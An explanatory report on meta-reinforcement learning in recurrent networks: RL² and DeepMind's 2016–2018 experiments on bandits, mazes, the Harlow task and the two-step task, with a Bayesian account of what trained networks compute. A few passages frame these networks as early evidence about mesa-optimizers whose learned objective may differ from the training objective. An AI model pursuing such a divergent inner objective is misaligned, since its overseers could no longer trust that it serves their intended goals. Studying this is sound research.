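# Meta-reinforcement learning in recurrent networks as early evidence about learned optimization

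## How a network can learn without changing its weights

Meta-reinforcement learning trains an artificial agent on many related tasks so that it learns new tasks of the same kind quickly. One form uses a recurrent neural network, which has an internal memory. Duan, Schulman and colleagues at Berkeley and OpenAI introduced this form in *RL2* (2016), and Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues at DeepMind introduced it independently in *Learning to Reinforcement Learn* (2016). Both groups trained a network slowly with an ordinary learning algorithm and then froze its weights. The network still improved at each new task as it gathered experience. It had acquired a learning procedure that no programmer had written. These small systems therefore bear on a later worry in AI safety, that training may produce systems that are themselves optimizers.

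### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, an agent repeatedly observes its environment, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. The policy is the rule that turns what the agent has observed into its next action, usually by giving each possible action a probability. Learning means changing the policy so that the total reward goes up. No teacher supplies the correct action, so the agent has to find good actions by trying them.

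The usual mathematical model of a reinforcement learning task is the Markov decision process, which has a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another under each action, a reward function, a distribution over starting states, a time limit T and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. The agent tries to maximize the expected value of the discounted sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … up to the time limit. With γ below 1, a reward counts for less the later it comes. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Hoppmann and Scholz, 2026) illustrates the model with a racing game. The state holds the view of the track and the car's speed, and the actions are steering, speed and braking. The reward is 1 at the finish line and 0 before it, so discounting makes a fast finish better than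 a slow one.

The simplest case of interest is the bandit problem, named after the "one-armed bandit", or slot machine. A player has a fixed number of pulls to spend on several machines ("arms"), each with its own unknown probability of paying out. There is no state to keep track of. The difficulty is dividing the pulls between exploration (trying arms to learn what they pay) and exploitation (pulling the arm that looks best so far). A player who explores too little may settle on a poor machine, while exploring too much wastes pulls on machines already known to be poor. Researchers often score a player by regret, which is the difference between the expected payouts of the best arm and the chosen arm, summed over all pulls.

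In many problems, called partially observable, the current observation leaves out something the agent needs. Schmidhuber (2015) explains in *On Learning to Think* that a policy without memory is enough only when the current input contains all the information needed for the best decision. Otherwise the agent must store earlier inputs, possibly for a long and unpredictable time.

A task with unknown rules is partially observable in this sense. Suppose the racing tracks in Hoppmann and Scholz's example differ in slipperiness, and no instrument in the car measures it. The driver can work it out only from how the car behaved in earlier bends. In a bandit problem, the hidden facts are the payout rates. Duan and colleagues trace this way of treating an unknown task back to Feldbaum's dual control theory of 1960, "dual" because the controller steers both the system and its own estimate of the system.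 Feldbaum had already pointed out that computing the best solution is possible in principle but usually impractical. Training a recurrent network is a way to get an approximate solution without that computation.

### Weights and activations

A neural network consists of many simple units joined by connections. Each unit has an activation, a number it recomputes at every step from the signals it receives. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects another. In a feedforward network, signals run only from input to output, and the network keeps nothing from one input to the next. A recurrent network also has loops, so its activations at each step depend partly on those from the step before. Schmidhuber describes the weights of such a network as its program. In this analogy, the activations are the contents of its working memory, and a program can handle new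 data without being rewritten.

One set of bandit tasks that Wang and colleagues used has two arms, one giving a reward with probability 0.75 and the other with probability 0.25. Which arm is better changes at random from task to task. A policy without memory averages 0.5 rewards per pull, because any preference for one arm helps in half of the tasks and hurts equally in the other half. A player can do better by remembering one number, a tally k that starts at zero. The player adds 1 whenever the first arm gives a reward or the second doesn't, and subtracts 1 whenever the first doesn't or the second does. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the first arm is better are then 3ᵏ to 1. The player pulls the first arm when k is positive, the second when it is negative, and either when it is zero. After a single pull, the expected reward from the next rises from 0.5 to 0.625, and over a long task it approaches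 0.75.

The rule in this example stays the same on every pull and in every task, and only k changes. A recurrent network could store k in the activation of one unit and the rule in its weights, and it would learn which arm is better without changing any weights. Nobody wrote such a rule into the networks of 2016. The training algorithm had to find some rule that earned reward, and researchers need experiments to identify that rule.

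### The two levels of learning

Meta-reinforcement learning sets up two learning processes, one inside the other. The formal statement by Wang and colleagues runs as follows. Let D be a probability distribution over tasks, each of which is a Markov decision process. The experimenter draws a task m from D and resets the network's activations to their starting values. The network then interacts with m for a fixed number of steps. At step t it has behind it the history

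Hₜ = (x₀, a₀, r₀, x₁, a₁, r₁, …, xₜ),

where x stands for observations, a for actions and r for rewards. The action aₜ is a function of the whole of Hₜ. In practice the network does not store the list. It compresses the history into its vector of activations hₜ, which it updates at each step:

hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, xₜ, aₜ₋₁, rₜ₋₁; θ).

Here θ stands for the weights, and the probabilities of the next action depend on hₜ and θ. When the interaction ends, the experimenter draws a new task and wipes the memory again. The whole span between two resets is a lifetime. (Duan and colleagues call it a trial and Wang and colleagues an episode. In Duan's terms a lifetime may contain several episodes, for instance two runs through the same maze, and the memory persists from one run to the next.)

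The outer process changes θ so as to maximize

J(θ) = E[r₀ + r₁ + r₂ + …],

the expected total reward over a lifetime, averaged over tasks drawn from D. Duan and colleagues discount the later rewards in the sum. Any standard reinforcement learning method can do this job. Wang and colleagues used an actor-critic method, in which a second output of the network estimates how much reward to expect. Actions that turn out better than the estimate become more probable, and those that turn out worse become less so. The activations at one step depend on inputs many steps earlier, so the same adjustments also alter what the network stores and how it uses what it has stored.

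The inner process is the change in hₜ within one lifetime. This report calls it the inner learner and calls the method that changes θ the training algorithm. In Wang and colleagues' first bandit experiment, the training algorithm ran for 20,000 lifetimes of 100 pulls each, or two million pulls in all, while the inner learner had only the 100 pulls of a single lifetime to find the better arm. To test the network, the experimenters set the training algorithm's learning rate to zero, which froze θ. Any improvement within a lifetime after that must come from changes in the network's activations.

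An inner learner can arise even though the objective contains no term that rewards learning. Duan and colleagues argue that if different tasks call for different behaviour, a network can get a high total reward over a lifetime only by using its history to infer what the current task requires. In the two-armed example, a network that ignores its history averages 0.5 per pull, while one that uses it can average up to 0.75. Counting reward over the whole lifetime also encourages exploration, since an early pull that yields little can lead to better pulls later. The reset clears what the network stored about the previous task, so the network has to identify each task afresh, and anything that carries over between tasks has to be stored in the weights.

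### Why the network receives its last action and reward

A conventional agent needs only observations as input, because the training algorithm handles the rewards. In the two-level arrangement, the reward goes both to the training algorithm, which uses it to adjust the weights, and into the network as an input at the next step. Once the weights are frozen, the inner learner can learn from rewards only through this input. When Wang and colleagues removed the reward input from their bandit networks and left the other inputs in place, performance fell to chance.

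The previous action must also be an input, because a payout of 1 is of little use without a record of which arm produced it. The network cannot simply recover that record from its own output, because the output is a set of probabilities and the action is drawn at random from them. Duan and colleagues add a fourth input, a flag that marks the end of an episode, so that the network can distinguish a fresh start in the same maze from a continuation of the last run.

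### Earlier work on fixed-weight learning

The idea that a network can learn with fixed weights is much older than 2016. Cotter and Conwell (1990), in *Fixed-weight networks can learn*, proved that recurrent networks with fixed weights can approximate learning algorithms that change weights, including most of those then in use. Younger, Conwell and Cotter (1999), in *Fixed-weight on-line learning*, showed how to design such networks. The recurrent loops store what the network has learned, and the weights encode the learning algorithm.

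*Meta-Learning with Backpropagation* (Younger, Hochreiter and Conwell, 2001) sketches the construction for a single connection. It starts with an ordinary connection and a learning rule that computes the new weight from the old one, the signals passing through the connection and an error term. A small recurrent network can compute the same rule, with the old weight circulating in a loop as a signal. A unit that multiplies the input by this signal then replaces the connection. The result behaves like the original, but the former weight is now an activation. Whether a quantity that functions as a weight is stored as a weight or an activation therefore depends on how one builds the system.

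In that construction, someone has to choose the learning rule. Letting training find the rule was the step that led to the 2016 work. *Learning To Learn Using Gradient Descent* (Hochreiter, Younger and Conwell, 2001) starts from the observation that any recurrent network, even one with random weights, is a learning machine, though at first a very bad one. Earlier researchers had improved such machines with genetic algorithms, which require too much computation for large networks. Hochreiter and colleagues instead used gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting every weight in the direction that reduces the error.

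The tasks were supervised, meaning each came with correct answers. Each task was a function whose value the network had to predict for one input after another. At each step, the network received the new input together with the correct answer to the previous one. It did not receive the current answer, which it could have just copied to the output. Every wrong prediction counted against the network, including those at the start of a new function, which pushed it to learn each function from few examples.

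Of the architectures they compared, only the long short-term memory (LSTM) network succeeded. An LSTM is a recurrent network with gates that control when information enters and leaves its memory cells. Wang and colleagues used the same type of network fifteen years later. One LSTM with 5,373 weights learned to approximate quadratic functions of two variables, with six random coefficients, after 35 examples of each function.

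Younger and colleagues also looked inside their trained networks in the 2001 paper. The network that learned Boolean functions of two arguments represented the sixteen possible functions with a binary code over four units. Another network, trained on functions with three continuous parameters, kept three continuous values in its memory cells. The network for quadratics produced a signal that shrank roughly in inverse proportion to the number of examples so far. Younger and colleagues believed that this signal gave early errors more influence, much as lowering a learning rate over time would. The Boolean network is the least impressive learner of the three, since it seems to do little more than work out which function on a short list applies. Younger and colleagues noted that this scheme would only suit small sets of functions. "Learning with fixed weights" evidently covers very different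 procedures.

Prokhorov, Feldkamp and Tyukin (2002) gave an overview of this work in *Adaptive behavior with fixed weights in RNN* and argued that such adaptation is a natural consequence of prior training. Early in 2016, Santoro and colleagues extended the supervised approach by adding an external memory for the network to use alongside its own activations. With the move to reinforcement learning later that year, networks had to learn how to collect evidence as well as how to use it, because a network playing a bandit gets information only about the arms it pulls, whereas a supervised network receives its examples whatever it predicts.

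### Learned starting points

Not all meta-learning works through activations. The best-known alternative is Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning (MAML), from 2017, which looks for a good set of starting weights. In Hoppmann and Scholz's notation the shared starting point is φ. For each task i the system takes one or more steps of gradient descent on that task's loss Lᵢ (a measure of error, or of reward with its sign reversed):

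θᵢ′ = φ − α∇Lᵢ(φ),

where α is the step size. An outer loop then adjusts φ so that the adapted weights θᵢ′ do well on fresh data from the same task. A MAML system goes on changing its weights whenever it meets a new task, and if someone freezes them it stops adapting.

In MAML, the designers chose gradient descent as the inner procedure. Its update rule and the loss it reduces are both in the code, and training supplies only the starting point. In the recurrent networks of 2016, training produces the inner procedure itself. Nobody wrote down its update rule, or its objective if it has one, and the rule can't simply be read off the weights. Wang and colleagues stressed that this learned procedure can differ sharply from the algorithm that produced it, both in how it updates the policy and in how it explores.

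In June 2019, "Risks from Learned Optimization" introduced the term "mesa-optimizer" for an optimizer inside a trained network and raised the concern that its objective might differ from the one used in training. Recurrent networks trained by meta-reinforcement learning, which seemed to resemble mesa-optimizers, had existed since 2016. They were small enough to train by the hundred, and the experimenters had written the task distributions themselves. Were these networks mesa-optimizers, and could safety researchers have used them to study mesa-optimization before it had a name?

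## What the experiments of 2016 to 2018 did and found

Whether these networks were optimizers depends partly on what they could do and how reliably they did it. Most of the evidence comes from the two papers that introduced the method in November 2016 and from *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system* (Wang, Kurth-Nelson, Botvinick and colleagues, 2018), which used the same kind of network as a model of the brain.

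### Bandits, random environments and mazes in RL²

Duan and colleagues used a network of 256 gated recurrent units (GRUs), a simpler relative of the LSTM. They trained it with Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO), which makes successful actions more likely but limits how far a single update can change the policy. Versions of the network that cleared part of their memory at each new episode, instead of keeping all of it until the next task, did no better.

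The bandit problems had 5, 10 or 50 arms and lasted 10, 100 or 500 pulls. Each arm's payout rate was a random number between 0 and 1. Duan and colleagues compared the trained network with several algorithms from the bandit literature. Thompson sampling draws a plausible payout rate for every arm, given the results so far, and pulls the arm with the highest draw. UCB1 adds a bonus to each arm's average payout, and the bonus shrinks as the arm is pulled more. The Gittins index is a number calculated for each arm from that arm's record alone, and it reflects both the arm's apparent payout and the value of learning more about it. If play goes on forever and later rewards count for less, always pulling the arm with the highest index is Bayes-optimal, meaning that no strategy earns a higher expected reward given the true distribution of tasks.

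Duan and colleagues gave Thompson sampling and the Gittins method the true distribution of payout rates and tuned every rival's settings for each size of problem, so the setup did not favour the network. The scores below are total rewards, averaged over 1,000 problems.

| Arms | Pulls | Random play | Thompson sampling | UCB1 | Gittins index | RL² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 5.0 | 5.7 | 6.7 | 6.6 | 6.7 |
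| 10 | 10 | 5.0 | 5.5 | 6.7 | 6.6 | 6.7 |
| 50 | 10 | 5.1 | 5.2 | 6.6 | 6.5 | 6.8 |
| 5 | 100 | 49.9 | 74.7 | 78.0 | 78.3 | 78.7 |
| 10 | 100 | 49.9 | 76.7 | 82.4 | 82.8 | 83.5 |
| 50 | 100 | 49.8 | 64.5 | 84.3 | 85.2 | 84.9 |
| 5 | 500 | 249.8 | 402.0 | 405.8 | 405.8 | 401.6 |
| 10 | 500 | 249.0 | 429.5 | 437.1 | 437.8 | 432.5 |
| 50 | 500 | 249.6 | 427.2 | 457.6 | 463.7 | 438.9 |

With 10 arms and 100 pulls, the network scored 83.5 and the Gittins method 82.8. The network could score higher because the Gittins method is guaranteed to be Bayes-optimal only for endless play, while these games had a fixed end, and because Duan and colleagues could compute the indices only approximately. The network fell behind in the long games. With 50 arms and 500 pulls, it scored 438.9 against the Gittins method's 463.7, so its advantage over random play was about 88 percent as large.

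That shortfall could have meant that the network was too small or retained too little information to carry out a good strategy over 500 pulls. To check, Duan and colleagues trained the same architecture by supervised learning to imitate recorded games played by the Gittins method. On new problems, the imitator scored as well as the Gittins method. The network could therefore implement a better learning procedure than the one reinforcement learning had found. An inner learner may thus fall well short of the best one its network could support, so a low score does not show what the network is incapable of.

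A bandit has no states, so it cannot test whether a network learns how its actions change its situation. To test this, Duan and colleagues generated random Markov decision processes with ten states and five actions. Each pair of state and action had its own average reward and its own probabilities of leading to each state. An episode lasted ten steps, and a lifetime contained between 10 and 100 episodes. They compared the network with algorithms that explicitly estimate the rewards and transition probabilities and then compute a policy from the estimates.

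In lifetimes of 10 episodes, the network earned 156.2 and the best rival method earned 150.2. At 50 episodes the network was only slightly ahead (936.1 to 930.7). At 100 episodes it earned 1,913.7, and four rival methods earned more, the best of them 1,973.9. Duan and colleagues suggest that short lifetimes call for early exploitation. Ten episodes allow only 100 steps, or two for each of the 50 combinations of state and action, which is too few to estimate the whole environment. Training for that exact length can teach a network to exploit a good-enough policy sooner. They again attribute the weaker results in longer lifetimes to the training algorithm, because its learning problem becomes harder as lifetimes grow.

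In the last experiment, the agent saw only first-person images of a maze and had to find a target in a random location. It received a reward of 1 for reaching the target, lost 0.04 at every step and lost 0.001 for hitting a wall. Each lifetime was two runs through the same maze, so a good agent would explore in the first run and go straight to the target in the second. The agent trained on 1,000 small mazes and was tested on 1,000 others.

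The average length of a successful run on the small mazes fell from 52.4 steps in the first run to 39.1 in the second, and the second run was no longer than the first in 91.7 percent of mazes. On larger mazes, which the agent had never seen in training, the average fell from 180.1 to 151.8 steps, but the second run was no longer than the first in only 71.4 percent of mazes. When Duan and colleagues let the agent continue for five runs, it got no faster after the second. The third run on the small mazes took 42.6 steps on average, slightly more than the second.

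These results are from the best training run, and performance varied greatly with the random starting weights. Even the best agent sometimes kept exploring in the second run after finding the target in the first. Its success came from an unreliable memory for one kind of fact, acquired over the two-run span of its training.

### Tasks with structure to exploit

Duan and colleagues mostly used tasks with little shared structure. Wang and colleagues were more interested in what a network would do with regularities that hold across all tasks. Their bandit network was a small LSTM with 48 units.

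Wang and colleagues began with two arms whose payout rates were independent random numbers. After the 20,000 training lifetimes, they froze the network's weights and tested it on 300 new problems. Its regret was lower than with Thompson sampling or UCB, but higher than with the Gittins method. The curves show the average of the best 5 out of 100 randomly chosen settings of the learning rate and discount factor. Wang and colleagues picked those five on one half of the test problems and plotted their results on the other half, so luck on the plotted problems did not inflate the scores. But the curves still reflect careful tuning, so a typical training run may well have done worse.

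Next they linked the arms so that the two payout rates always added up to 1, so a win on one arm counted as evidence against the other. Networks trained on such problems performed about as well as the Gittins method and better than networks trained on independent arms. Networks trained on rates of 0.25 and 0.75 did as well on the harder pairing of 0.4 and 0.6 as networks trained on that pairing, or marginally better. Training on the hard problems alone transferred poorly to the easier ones, and training on any linked arms hurt performance on independent ones.

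In all these bandits, a player gets information as a by-product of trying to win. In another experiment, a player could give up reward on the first pull to learn which arm was best. The bandit had eleven arms and allowed only five pulls. Nine arms always paid 1, and one target arm, in a new position each time, paid 5. The eleventh arm paid between 0.1 and 1, and the amount identified the target. A payout of 0.2, for example, meant that the target was arm 2. On the first pull, the eleventh arm pays 0.55 on average, while any other arm pays 1.4. A player who starts with the eleventh arm can then pull the target four times, for an expected total of 20.55. A player who instead tries the ordinary arms in turn until finding the target can expect 11.

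The trained network pulled the eleventh arm once and then stayed on the target. Thompson sampling never does this, even with the true distribution of tasks, because it only pulls arms that might be the best one, and the eleventh arm is never the best. UCB did even worse because it tried every arm once, even after finding the target. The eleventh arm was informative in every task, so training could store that fact in the weights, and the network only had to learn the position of the target during each lifetime.

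The fourth bandit experiment let the payout rates drift. In some lifetimes they changed quickly and in others slowly, and nothing but the rewards told the network which kind it was in. A simple learner for such a problem keeps an estimate V of an arm's value and updates it after each reward r by the Rescorla–Wagner rule,

V ← V + α(r − V),

where α is the learning rate. A high α suits a fast-changing world, in which old results soon become useless. With a low α the estimate averages over many pulls, which is better when little changes. The network achieved lower regret than this rule with its best fixed α of 0.5, and lower regret than Thompson sampling and UCB.

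To find out why, Wang and colleagues fitted the Rescorla–Wagner rule to the network's choices. The fit was better when α could differ between groups of lifetimes, and the estimated α was higher where payout rates changed quickly. When they ran the same analysis on choices from a real Rescorla–Wagner learner with a fixed α, letting α vary did not improve the fit. So the network learned faster when payout rates changed faster. But it was probably not computing the Rescorla–Wagner rule itself. The fit improved further when the model included a rate of unexplained lapses, which Wang and colleagues took as a sign that the network used a different procedure. The estimated α describes the network's behaviour and may not be stored in any one unit.

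Without the reward input, the network performed at chance even on the easiest linked-arm problem, so its good results with that input could not have come from a fixed strategy stored in the weights.

### Learning from a single outcome

The tasks so far had very simple inputs. For a harder case, Wang and colleagues adapted a 1949 study by the psychologist Harry Harlow. Harlow offered monkeys two unfamiliar objects, one of which covered a piece of food. The same object covered the food for several rounds, while the objects' positions changed at random, and then Harlow introduced a new pair. The first choice with each pair was a guess, but after long practice the monkeys chose correctly from the second round onwards, whichever object they had tried first.

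In the simulated version, the agent viewed a screen and chose one of two photographs by turning towards it. One photograph gave a reward of 1 and the other a reward of -1. A lifetime had up to ten rounds with the same pair, and the test photographs had never appeared in training. Successful networks matched the monkeys, choosing correctly in every round after the first with their weights frozen.

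Many networks did not reach the highest possible performance. Wang and colleagues trained 100 networks that differed only in their random seed, which fixes the starting weights and other chance events in training. With the best settings, 43 percent of the seeds reached the maximum when the network had two LSTM layers, and 26 percent did so with one layer. In 2018 they repeated the experiment with six rounds per lifetime, and 14 of 50 networks (28 percent) reached the maximum. The learning curves in the 2018 paper average only those 14. Even among them, the time from first beating chance to near-perfect play ranged from 1,500 to 82,760 lifetimes.

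Some of the failures are not evidence against the inner learner, because an agent in this task also had to recognize images, keep facing the screen and fixate a cross before each round. Many networks spent much of their early training on these skills. Still, the rates show that suitable tasks and rewards did not guarantee the outcome, at least within the training time allowed.

The 2018 paper includes a variant of Harlow's task with a new losing photograph in every round, to test for a simpler method that could in principle solve the original task, such as learning only which of two familiar pictures to approach. The network performed identically on the variant, so it could identify an unfamiliar image as the winner after one outcome and keep treating it as the winner while the alternatives changed.

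The seventh of the 2016 experiments was a reinterpretation of an existing navigation study. An agent in a fixed maze had to find a goal that moved to a new alcove in each lifetime. It needed about 100 steps to reach the goal the first time and about 30 on later visits. A feedforward network, which had no memory, did not improve in this way.

### The two-step task and its ambiguity

The experiment that matters most for the question of learned optimization seemed to show a network planning. Neuroscientists distinguish model-free learners, which store a value for each action and raise it when reward follows, from model-based learners, which evaluate actions at the moment of choice by predicting where they lead. Wang and colleagues trained their network with a model-free algorithm, then used a test from neuroscience to see whether the inner learner might nevertheless behave like a model-based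 one.

In each round of the two-step task, the player chooses between actions A and B. In the 2016 version, A led to state S with probability 0.75 and to state T with probability 0.25, while B had the opposite probabilities. One state then gave a reward with probability 0.9, and the other with probability 0.1. The better state varied from lifetime to lifetime, but the transition probabilities stayed the same.

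Rounds with a rare transition distinguish model-free from model-based learners. Suppose a player chooses A, lands in T through a rare transition and receives a reward. A simple model-free learner credits A and tends to choose it again. A model-based learner raises its estimate of T's value and tends to switch to B, because B usually leads to T. Experimenters therefore measure the "stay probability", the proportion of rounds in which the player repeats its previous choice, separately for each combination of transition and outcome. The frozen network showed a fully model-based pattern.

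That pattern does not prove planning, as Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015) had already shown with simulated players in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?* One problem is a measurement artefact, which on a simplified version of the task made even a plain model-free learner that ignored transitions appear to respond to them. Once a learner has found the better action, it strongly prefers that action and gets more rewards after common transitions and more misses after rare ones. Rounds with those outcomes therefore come disproportionately from periods when the learner was likely to repeat its choice anyway. Adding a term to the statistical analysis for the tendency to repeat correct choices removes this artefact.

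No such correction removes the second problem. Akam and colleagues built two players that never look ahead and still appear model-based after the correction. The first, called "reward-as-cue", responds to the last outcome by four fixed rules: after a reward in S choose A, after a reward in T choose B, and after a miss in either state do the reverse. The second, "latent-state", keeps a running estimate of the probability that S is currently the better state and, by fixed habit, chooses A when S seems better and B when T does. Its choices looked much like those of a real planner, and it earned about as much reward. When Akam and colleagues fitted explicit models of both players to simulated data, they could still tell them apart, so the difference is detectable in principle.

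The 2016 version of the task makes the second strategy especially easy. The player needs only a tally k, like the one for the two-armed bandit, that rises by 1 after a reward in S or a miss in T and falls by 1 after the other two outcomes. The odds that S is the better state are then 9ᵏ to 1, and the player chooses A when k is positive and B when it is negative. After a rare transition to T and a reward, k falls, so the player becomes more likely to switch from A to B, as a planner would. No other strategy does better on average, because both states are equally informative. The rule requires no look-ahead. Training could have stored the connection between "S is better" and "choose A" in the weights, because it was the same in every lifetime.

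Wang and colleagues raised this doubt themselves, writing that they suspected their network was a model-free system with a suitable representation of the task. Kool, Cushman and Gershman (2016) had found by simulation, in *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?*, that planning does not improve accuracy in the original version of the task. Following them, Wang and colleagues used a variant that rewards model-based behaviour. This gave the network a reason to take transitions into account, but not to do so by planning, since a latent-state player earns just as much reward.

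In 2018 Wang and colleagues returned to the task with a version in which the better state could also change during a lifetime, with a 2.5 percent chance each round. All eight networks they trained showed the model-based pattern. They ruled out the reward-as-cue player, whose choices depend only on the last round, by analyzing how the last five rounds influenced the networks' choices. They also compared the network's reward prediction errors (the differences between the reward it expected and what it then encountered) with those of two reference algorithms, a planner and a model-free learner. The planner's errors accounted for 89 percent of the variance, and the distinctive part of the model-free learner's errors accounted for almost none.

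This is weaker evidence for planning than it looks, because the reference planner tracked the probability that one particular state was the better one, and a latent-state player tracks the same quantity. Wang and colleagues therefore conceded in their supplementary analyses that they could not rule out the latent-state strategy.

They then designed a test in which fixed habits would not be enough. A network of 128 units had to move through an environment with 32 states. The connections between states never changed, but the rewards moved to new positions in every lifetime, in over a billion possible arrangements, and the network received the current arrangement as an input. It had five steps to process this input before it could act, and then five moves. On arrangements it had never seen, it scored close to the best possible and beat a player that always took the shortest path to the largest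 reward. Its estimate of future reward became more accurate during the five waiting steps, and its activations began to differ depending on the moves it would make later.

Wang and colleagues interpreted this as an idiosyncratic form of planning. The result is better evidence of look-ahead than anything in the two-step task, but it comes from a detailed analysis of one trained network and does not identify the steps of the computation. Unlike in the other tasks, the network was told where the rewards were, so it did not have to learn this from experience. The result suggests that such networks may compute plans in their activations, but it leaves open whether the inner learners in the bandit and two-step experiments did so.

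Later experimenters changed the two-step task to close the loophole. In *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection*, the transition probabilities occasionally reverse, so that A usually leads to T. A habit of choosing A whenever S gives good rewards then fails, while a player that tracks where actions lead can adjust. The 2016 and 2018 networks were not tested on this version.

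### A model of the prefrontal cortex

The 2018 paper offered a theory of how animals learn. On the standard account, brief changes in dopamine release signal a reward prediction error, and this signal strengthens or weakens connections between neurons. But recordings from the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, had found neurons whose activity tracks recent actions, recent rewards and the current values of options. The brain therefore seemed to have a second system, which learns from reward through changes in neural activity rather than in connections. Wang and colleagues proposed that the dopamine system trains this second system.

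Under the theory, the effect requires three conditions. The prefrontal cortex and the deeper structures it connects to must form a recurrent network that receives information about past actions and rewards. A model-free learning process driven by dopamine must adjust that network's connections. And the animal must face a series of related tasks, so that it keeps having to adapt. Each assumption had support in earlier research, and the new claim was that the three together are enough to produce a second learning algorithm in the network's activity. Each of the six simulations reproduced a known finding while the network's weights were frozen, including findings from the Harlow and two-step experiments.

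One simulation used a task in which monkeys choose between two targets, and a target becomes more likely to give a reward the longer the monkey goes without choosing it. Monkeys divide their choices between the targets roughly in proportion to the rewards they get from each. The network did the same, even at reward rates that Wang and colleagues had kept out of its training. Its units carried information about the last action, the last reward, the combination of the two and the value of the options, the same variables that experimenters had found in prefrontal neurons.

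A second simulation again used changing payout rates, this time to match an experiment in which people had learned faster during unstable periods. The network also learned faster during such periods, and 37 percent of its units tracked how unstable the current period was. Because this correlation does not show that the network uses the information, Wang and colleagues lowered the activity of the two units most strongly associated with instability, and the network's estimated learning rate fell. This was the most direct evidence in the three works that a particular part of the activations governs how the inner learner learns.

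Wang and colleagues could see learning in progress when they reduced the bandit networks' activations to two dimensions. The pattern moved towards one of two ends as evidence for one arm or the other built up. On difficult problems, it sometimes moved towards one end and then turned back when later results contradicted the early ones. Networks trained on linked arms, where one number describes the whole task, finished with patterns spread along a single line. The activations evidently summarized the evidence so far, which suggests a Bayesian interpretation.

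Another simulation modeled an experiment on inference in monkeys, in which only one of two targets gave a reward and the targets sometimes switched roles. Once monkeys had found that one target's reward had changed, their dopamine response to the other target changed too, before they had any new experience with it. The network's prediction errors changed in the same way. Its activations represented which target currently gave a reward, and this representation flipped after a single surprising outcome. The same network produces the reward estimate used in the prediction error, so the training signal reflected what the inner learner had inferred.

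The last simulation gave a new interpretation of experiments that manipulate dopamine. Researchers had suppressed dopamine in rats at the moment when one lever delivered food, and the rats came to prefer that lever less. The usual explanation is that the missing signal altered connections between neurons. Wang and colleagues built a version of their network that received the prediction error as an input instead of the reward, then altered that input. The network's preferences shifted as the rats' had, although its weights were fixed. Dopamine might therefore also provide information to the fast learning process.

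The theory has clear limits as neuroscience, and Wang and colleagues state several of them. They aimed to reproduce qualitative effects and did not fit the model to data in detail. Most simulations treated the whole prefrontal cortex as one uniform network, although its regions have different functions, and the LSTM's gates may or may not have counterparts in the brain. A more substantive difficulty is that people seem to use both model-based and model-free control. *Understanding dual process cognition via the minimum description length principle* (2024) describes the prevailing view that the brain has two distinct systems, one goal-directed and one habitual. The 2018 network was purely model-based in the two-step task, unlike the human participants in the original study, and Wang and colleagues left open how their theory should account for evidence of both systems.

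They also proposed two tests, predicting that disturbing dopamine signals during early training would prevent model-based behaviour from developing, and that disabling the prefrontal cortex would remove the model-based component from dopamine signals. Evidence on the mechanism was still incomplete in 2026. *Meta-learning is expressed through altered prefrontal cortical dynamics* (2026) reports systematic changes in prefrontal activity in rats learning a new foraging rule, which fits the general idea, but it also describes the circuits behind meta-learning as poorly understood. Even if the theory is wrong about brains, the artificial networks still learned with their weights frozen, so this matters little for the question of learned optimization.

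### How the inner learner differed from the training algorithm

The two groups of 2016 used different recurrent networks and different training algorithms, so the effect did not depend on one particular network or algorithm. The inner learners also differed from the algorithms that produced them. In the eleven-armed bandit, the training algorithm explored by trying actions at random, while the trained network went directly to the most informative arm. In the two-step task, a model-free algorithm produced behaviour that took the task's structure into account.

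The learning rates differed as well. In the 2018 simulation with unstable payouts, Wang and colleagues set the training algorithm's learning rate to 0.00005, and the rates they estimated from the network's choices were orders of magnitude higher. The first rate scales changes to weights and the second scales changes to an estimate of value, so they do not measure quite the same thing. In practice, though, training took 40,000 lifetimes of 200 choices each, while the trained network adjusted to a change in payouts within a single lifetime.

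Nearly all of this evidence is about behaviour. It shows that the networks adapted, and did so differently from their training algorithms, but several procedures could produce the same choices. In the two-step task, for example, the tally that solves the task without searching would earn rewards similar to those of a planner that searches ahead.

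## What the trained network computes

According to the leading account, which is Bayesian, training on a distribution of tasks pushes a network towards the Bayes-optimal policy, and its activations come to track a belief state. A belief state is a summary of past observations that keeps everything they reveal about the current task. The tally k in the earlier bandit and two-step examples is a simple one. Researchers have since compared the behaviour and internal states of trained networks with those of ideal Bayesian players.

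### Why training favours Bayesian behaviour

The hidden variable here is the task m, which the network never receives as an input. Given the history Hₜ, Bayes' rule assigns each task the probability

bₜ(m) = P(m | Hₜ) ∝ D(m) · P(Hₜ | m),

where ∝ means "proportional to". The last factor multiplies the probabilities of all the network's actions by the probabilities of all the observations and rewards that followed. Because the network cannot see m, it gives an action the same probability after a given history whichever task it is in. The action probabilities therefore cancel, and only the task's responses count as evidence. One step later the belief is

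bₜ₊₁(m) ∝ bₜ(m) · P(rₜ, xₜ₊₁ | m, xₜ, aₜ).

The new belief depends only on the old belief and the latest step. A recurrent network similarly computes its new activations from its old activations and the latest step, so it has the right form to carry a belief forward.

These probabilities enter through the frequencies in the training data, and the training algorithm never computes them. Consider 1,000 lifetimes on the bandit whose arms give a reward with probabilities 0.75 and 0.25, in which the network starts by pulling the first arm. The first arm is the better one in about 500 of these lifetimes, and it gives a reward in about 375 of those. In the other 500, it gives a reward in about 125. So three quarters of the 500 lifetimes that begin with a reward come from tasks in which the first arm is better. The network has received identical inputs in all 500, so it has to respond the same way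 each time, and the response that yields the most reward on average is the best one for a 3-to-1 mixture of the two tasks.

The same reasoning applies to every history. A policy that maximizes J, the expected reward over a lifetime, must choose actions that maximize expected future reward under the belief bₜ, which makes it Bayes-optimal. For a bandit with n pulls left, the value of holding belief b is

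V(b, n) = maxₐ E[r + V(b′, n − 1)], with V(b, 0) = 0,

where b′ is the belief after the result of the next pull. Because b′ appears in the formula, an action can be worth taking for the information it brings. Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, set out the general argument for networks with memory. It identifies the best possible policy, but it doesn't guarantee that training will find that policy, and it leaves open how a network would carry it out.

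### Two pulls on two arms

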